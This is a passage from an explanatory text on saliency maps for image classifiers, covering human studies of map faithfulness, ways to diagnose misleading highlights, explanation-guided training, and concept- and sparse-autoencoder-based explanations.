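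Faithfulness may still matter despite these results. Methods that differ in faithfulness also differ in how their maps look, so a faithful map may lose to a less faithful one that is easier to read. Baer and colleagues separated faithfulness from appearance by changing only how accurate the highlights were. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a highlight marked that stretch. In three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlight partly off that stretch.

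Participants first practised on 20 curves and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers on 20 more without being told whether they were right. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Highlight on the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
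| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% faithfulness than with perfect highlights, but the result for 85% was inconclusive. Going from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference. Many people learned little even from perfect highlights. Some predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern, so a good forward simulation score doesn't guarantee that a person can explain what the model does.

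People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct. The exact threshold won't carry over to photographs, because people can use what they already know to correct for errors in the highlight. A highlight that is 30% off a cat's ear still shows most viewers that the ear mattered, but people can't make that correction on an unfamiliar curve.

### Choosing a test

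The right test depends on what the map is for. Mathematical checks should come first, because there is no point in recruiting people to study a map that doesn't reflect the model.

| Purpose | Test | Compare with | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose colours or a layout | Ratings of the same scores drawn in different ways | The current display | Preference, and whether people read the map correctly |
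| Teach users how a model behaves | Forward simulation on new images, without maps | No map and an uninformative map | Agreement with the model's answers, and people's description of its rule |
| Find shortcuts before release | Spotting a faulty model | No map and an uninformative map, each with both a faulty and a sound model | Faulty models rejected and sound models accepted |
| Help doctors or other experts decide | Real decisions by those experts | The model's answer alone and with an uninformative map | Correct decisions, separately for the model's right and wrong answers |

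In each case, different people should see the different versions, so that nobody carries over what they learned from another version. The last row needs separate results for images the model gets right and images it gets wrong, because a map that makes people agree with the model more often will help on the first group and do harm on the second. If the model is right on 90% of the test images, people's average accuracy can rise even though they miss more of the model's mistakes.

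Tests with online participants can be cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, and Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM experiment with 50 people. Designing the task takes most of the work, and both groups published their materials for others to reuse. Experts cost more and are harder to recruit, so it makes sense to try the task on other people first, as long as the final test uses the people who will rely on the map.

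## When the highlight makes no sense: causes and remedies

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat on a lawn "cat", but the highlight covers a patch of grass next to the animal. The classifier may have used the grass, the attribution method may have marked the wrong place, or the patch may contain something the viewer has missed, such as the tip of the cat's tail. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to identify the cause before changing anything.

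### Finding the cause

The most direct test is to alter the patch and see how the score changes. In this invented example, the original photograph has a cat score of 0.92.

| Edit | Score if the classifier uses the grass | Score if the method marked the wrong place | Score if the classifier uses the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole patch with paving | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Turn the grass into paving but keep the tail | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
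| Remove the tail but keep the grass | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

The first edit shows whether the patch matters, and the other two show what in the patch matters. If covering the patch barely changes the score, the rest of the lawn may be making up for it, so the whole lawn should be replaced before concluding that the explanation method is at fault. If the score does drop, repeating the edit with gravel or carpet helps check whether the classifier is reacting to the paving.

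A second attribution method is a useful cross-check if it works differently from the first. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared gradients with LIME on a classifier of handwritten digits that relied on a grey square in the corner of the picture. Both methods highlighted the square. On a classifier trained on a table that combined measurements of flowers and tumours, gradients marked the flower measurements as important, but LIME found only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Removing the flower measurements cut the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 81%, so LIME had missed features that the classifier used.

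*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes how a method can highlight irrelevant grass. With random masks, as in RISE, the grass gets credit for whatever is visible alongside it, and it gets more credit when each mask hides less. Suppose the score is 1 when the cat's face is visible and 0 otherwise. If each region is visible in 90% of the masks, the face gets an importance of 1 and the grass gets 0.9. This gap is so small that random variation can rank the grass above the face. Hiding half of the regions in each mask lowers the grass to 0.5, and using more masks reduces the random variation.

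A developer can check whether the viewer has missed something by looking at the highlights on more photographs with the same label. If the highlights fall on tails whether the animal is on a lawn, a carpet or a sofa, the classifier probably uses tails. With medical images, the developer should ask an expert, who may recognize a sign of disease in skin that looks healthy to the developer.

The viewer's conclusion has to be one that a test could refute. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which surveys how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing programs, criticizes interpretations that fail this requirement, such as the claim that a program had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. "The lawn confused the classifier" is just as vague. A testable claim would be that the cat score will fall if the lawn is replaced with paving.

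### Penalizing importance in the wrong place

If the classifier does use the grass, the remedy is to change the classifier. Explanation-guided training does this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = classification error + λ × importance outside the human region

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one version of the classifier relies on the grass, with a classification error of 0.05 and an importance of 0.60 outside the region that people marked. Another relies on the cat, with an error of 0.11 and an outside importance of 0.10. Ordinary training favours the first version. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.35 and 0.16, so training favours the second.

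Ross and colleagues used gradients as the measure of importance, because a program can compute them quickly enough to do so at every training step. Their penalty for one picture is:

λ × Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

Aᵢ is 1 if people marked pixel i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the probability of class k. The penalty shrinks gradients at irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging them at relevant ones. A relevant pixel can rightly have a small gradient when the classifier is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

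λ is hard to choose because developers usually pick the setting that gives the best accuracy on held-out pictures, and if those pictures contain the same shortcut, this favors classifiers that use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the classification error. In their test, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a much larger λ made the classification error negligible compared with the penalty, and the classifier did no better than guessing.

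Their main image test used the digits with grey squares. In the training pictures, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. The network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on ordinary digits. Penalizing the gradients inside the squares raised test accuracy to the level of the network trained on ordinary digits.

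People need to mark only some of the pictures. On a set of tiny artificial images, the researchers made a network switch from one rule to another by marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the set. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some marked images. The researchers also tried a version that needs no marks. It trains a series of networks and penalizes each one for relying on the pixels that earlier ones relied on most. An expert then picks the network whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits, the second network already avoided the squares, but some later ones used them again.

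### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary photographs with a training procedure called the neural harmonizer. It uses the ClickMe maps, in which players had marked the parts of an object that identify it, and compares them with the network's gradient map at several levels of blur:

loss = λ₁ × Σ over blur levels ‖(network map)⁺ − (human map)⁺‖ + classification error + λ₂ × Σ weights²

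Before the comparison, the program rescales both maps to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ⁺ means that the program sets negative values to zero, so only areas of above-average importance count. For photographs without a human map, only the classification error counts.

The researchers trained four networks this way. A vision transformer's match with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the level of agreement between people, and its accuracy rose by 4%. EfficientNetB0 also matched people much better, but its accuracy barely changed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) uses the procedure on six networks and calls it a partial solution to the growing mismatch between networks and human perception.

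By itself, the better match could just mean that the networks had learned to produce the right gradients. More convincingly, the harmonized networks also became more like people in how quickly they recognized animals as more of the important regions became visible, although they weren't trained to do this. We can't infer much from the gain in accuracy about whether the networks rely on shortcuts, because ImageNet's test photographs probably contain many of the same ones as its training photographs.

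### Replacing the human marks

Marking images by hand takes a lot of work, so newer methods try to avoid it. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes some methods that combine several people's marks and others that need no marks, including one that selects during training which pixels to hide.

*Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) gets the reference map from a model that matches images to text. Given the word "digit", this model highlights the digit in each picture. The classifier first trains only to make its class activation map resemble this highlight, and then trains on the labels as well. The table shows accuracy on test pictures where the shortcut no longer works. In the colour test, each digit had its own colour during training, and the researchers reversed the colours for testing.

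| Training | Colour shortcut | Corner square |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 52.8% |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 64.9% | 96.2% |

The 2017 penalty works almost perfectly on the square but does nothing about the colour, presumably because the colour is on the digit itself. A penalty on importance outside the digit can't remove it. Yang and colleagues did better partly because they reduced the reference map to a thin band around the digit's edge, which pushes the network to rely on shape.

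Their method is also not fully automatic. For the corner squares, they gave the model background words such as "corner patch", so someone already had to know what the shortcut was. *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026) extends the approach to shortcuts such as background and texture.

Language can also help with more realistic pictures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested classifiers on photographs of faces in which hair colour predicted gender during training. Language guidance improved performance by 22% on blond men and 70% on women who weren't blonde, two groups missing from the training pictures. These gains are better evidence than a tidier map, because a classifier that relied on hair colour would get these photographs wrong.

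### When the map improves but the model doesn't

Guided training aims to improve both the classifier's reasons and its maps, but a classifier can satisfy the penalty without giving up the shortcut. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao (2023) counts maps that fall on the object as an added benefit because users find them easier to understand.

Because of saturation, which also made gradient maps miss the importance of very clear whiskers, a classifier can have a low gradient penalty and still rely on a coloured square in the corner. If the square is strong enough for the score to have levelled off, the penalty is zero even though the classifier depends entirely on the square. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the score flat around the training pictures.

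Earlier, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) noted in *VisFIS* that models that answer questions about images had improved even when researchers replaced the regions people had marked with random ones, so agreement with people can't have been the reason for the improvement. They found that more plausible explanations go with better accuracy only if the explanations are also faithful. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found that text classifiers could satisfy a penalty on their last layer's attention with little sign of relying more on the words people had marked.

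Dembinsky and colleagues tested the problem systematically in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the study with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs, using three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, and a colour tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. In the main test, it matched only by chance, or 10% of the time with ten kinds of clothing.

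They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer with four additions to the classification loss, all taken from Ying and colleagues. Two change the training pictures, and two act on the gradient map. The table summarizes the results for the convolutional network.

| Addition | What it does | Accuracy without the shortcut | Importance on the garment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Also trains on the garment alone, on a plain background | Clearest gains | Modest gains |
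| Uncertainty | Trains the network to be undecided when the garment is covered | Rarely improved | No consistent gain |
| Invariance | Penalizes importance outside the garment | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |
| Alignment | Rewards maps that resemble the garment's outline | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |

Changing the pictures raised accuracy by at most 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for acting on the map. The 1.6 points may be an overestimate, because for each addition the researchers reported the λ that gave the highest accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts.

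To see what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues also showed them the garment alone and the shortcut alone:

foreground preference = accuracy on garments alone − accuracy on shortcuts alone

A network that classifies 40% of the garments correctly but gives the matching label for 90% of the coloured squares has a preference of −50 points. Sufficiency moved the networks most reliably towards the garment, especially when the shortcut was a square or a strongly predictive background. It worked less well against the tint, because the garment keeps its colour when it is cut out.

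Training had penalized plain gradients, and the improvement in the maps carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but much less to occlusion, LIME and SHAP. This would be expected if training had changed the gradients more than it changed the network's dependence on the shortcut.

Improving the network's behaviour didn't guarantee better maps either. When backgrounds were strongly predictive, Sufficiency made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment. Yet all six kinds of map became less faithful, according to a test that alters pixels in order of importance.

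The most instructive case combined all four additions against a square that matched the label 95% of the time. Accuracy without the shortcut rose, the network relied more on the garment, and the maps moved onto the garment, but the faithfulness scores fell. Without those scores, a developer would probably conclude that the problem was solved. The researchers' interpretation is that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the network had. The original maps, which highlighted the square, had correctly shown that a poor classifier was relying on it.

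Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. Before guided training, a highlight on the garment is at least weak evidence that the network uses the garment. Afterwards, it is much weaker evidence, because training rewarded the network for producing that highlight. A developer should test the trained network on pictures where the shortcut is missing or misleading, and draw the maps with a method not used in training.

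Guided training could still be useful, since the study tested it only on small, artificial pictures and used only plain gradients as the training signal. The averages may also include weak shortcuts that left little to correct, which could partly explain why Ross and colleagues saw a much larger improvement. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that penalties on the map can help when the reference region has a causal basis, as in work on cracks in materials, where the region came from the stress field around the crack's tip.

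A study of classifiers trained with expert-drawn masks supports their caution. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that such training could improve accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, but the improvement wasn't closely related to how far the saliency maps had moved towards the marked features. They suggest that the cause of poor generalization, such as a colour tint, isn't always in a particular part of the image.

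### Training for cleaner gradients

Sometimes the highlight makes no sense because it is a scatter of dots. Bhusal and colleagues reduce the scatter by changing how the classifier trains, without telling it where to look. They start with adversarial training, in which a program searches for the tiny change δ to each training picture that most increases the classification error, and then trains the network on the altered picture:

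minimize the average of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of error(x + δ)]

The number ε limits how much any pixel may change. A network trained this way reacts less to tiny changes in irrelevant pixels, so its gradient maps have fewer stray dots. The researchers also work out what controls the stability of a map for a one-layer network with the score H(w·x):

change in the gradient map ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × change in the picture

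H″ measures how sharply the slope of H changes. If the slope changes gradually, similar pictures get similar maps.

Adversarial training alone made the maps more stable when the researchers added noise to the picture, but it had a side effect: the maps could change noticeably even when the class scores hardly did. To counter this, the researchers blurred the feature maps after an early layer, mixed the blurred channels, and added the result to the original feature maps. This undid about two thirds of the side effect on small pictures of clothing but almost none of it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

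The 65 graduate students in their study each had at least a year's experience in computer vision. They rated plain gradient maps for 20 pictures of clothing and everyday objects. Each picture had one map from each of three networks, and the maps weren't labeled by network. The table also shows the networks' accuracy, including on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs that the students didn't see.

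| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map gives enough information, out of 5 | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification, out of 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as the most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

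Students called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and said the smoothed ones matched the object better. But without seeing the accuracy figures, they also put more trust in the classifications of networks that were about 10 points less accurate, which shows that a clean map can make a worse classifier look better.

On ImageNette, adversarial training made the map clearer but lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. Few developers would accept that loss unless they also needed protection against deliberately altered images, which is the method's usual purpose. The new map also explains the new classifier, so it doesn't show why the original one labelled the cat photograph as it did.

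### Naming what is in the highlight

If the classifier used the tip of the tail and the viewer saw only grass, the explanation needs to describe what is in the patch, but neither the classifier nor the attribution method needs fixing. *Sparks of Explainability* considers this possibility alongside training models to resemble people, and introduces CRAFT, a method that extracts the visual concepts a network uses and estimates the importance of each.

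Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine concepts with saliency maps. Their program works in five steps:

1. A language model lists visible attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill.
2. A segmentation program looks for these attributes in photographs of the class. The program discards attributes that are rare or that cover too little of the object.
3. For each remaining concept, it averages the classifier's internal activity over 100 image segments that show the concept, and subtracts the average over 100 segments that show other concepts. The result is the concept's vector.
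4. In a new photograph, it finds where the classifier's feature maps match the vector, and multiplies this by the relevance that LRP assigns to the class.
5. It blanks out the places where it found the concept and measures how much the class probability p falls.

The fall gives the concept's weight:

weight = (p with the concept − p without it) / p with the concept

If blanking out the tail lowers the cat probability from 0.90 to 0.54, "striped tail" gets a weight of 0.36/0.90 = 0.4. The final saliency map is the weighted sum of the concepts' maps, and a viewer can also look at each concept separately. Weighting the concepts this way makes the test of altering a region part of the explanation, although blanking out a region can itself disturb the classifier.

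To test whether people understood the concepts, Elisha and colleagues showed 58 people a photograph with one concept highlighted. Participants chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class, each illustrated with example images. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, two earlier concept methods. Guessing would give 20%. This suggests ConEx's concepts are fairly easy to recognize and tell apart, but the task didn't test whether people could predict the classifier's answers, and it didn't include ordinary saliency maps.

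ConEx seems poorly suited to finding shortcuts. Its list of concepts starts from what a language model associates with the class, and the program then favours concepts that lie on the object. "Grass" would probably never be listed for "cat", so the explanation might attribute the label to the ears, eyes and tail even if the classifier had relied on the grass. ConEx's concept maps also work only for convolutional networks so far.

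Sparse autoencoders avoid a fixed list of concepts by looking for patterns in the classifier's own activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each patch of a picture as a combination of a few features from a long list. It takes the numbers e that the first network computes for the patch, turns them into feature strengths z, and tries to rebuild e from z:

z = σ(W(e − b) + c)

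rebuilt e = Dz + b

Training adjusts W, D and c so that the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals while most entries in z are small or zero. The function σ helps keep them that way, and b is a fixed offset. Ideally, each feature will then stand for one thing a person can name, such as fur or grass.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A captioning model described each square of a 4 by 4 grid laid over pictures that strongly activated a feature. A language model received the captions for five pictures, along with the feature's strength in each square, and generated a description of what the feature might stand for. It then used this description to predict the feature's strength in other pictures. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, so a score of 1 would mean that the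 description predicts the feature perfectly.

The researchers tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and picture collection. The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the original numbers, but their features' average score was only 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of feature interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with each other. An autoencoder can therefore do well on the measure its designers report even when most of its features are hard to describe.

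A small survey suggests that the score reflects human understanding to some extent. People described two features and predicted their strength, scoring an average of 0.51 for one that responded to branches and 0.63 for one that responded to water. The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 pictures, its scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but with so few pictures the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.13 to 0.87.

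Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the captions lose visual detail, so some of the low scores may be due to the captioning model. A feature that consistently responds to a particular texture of fur could still score badly because the captions only mention "brown". Even a feature that everyone would call "grass" shows only that the network detected grass. A developer would still have to remove that feature and rerun the classifier to find out whether it affected the cat score.
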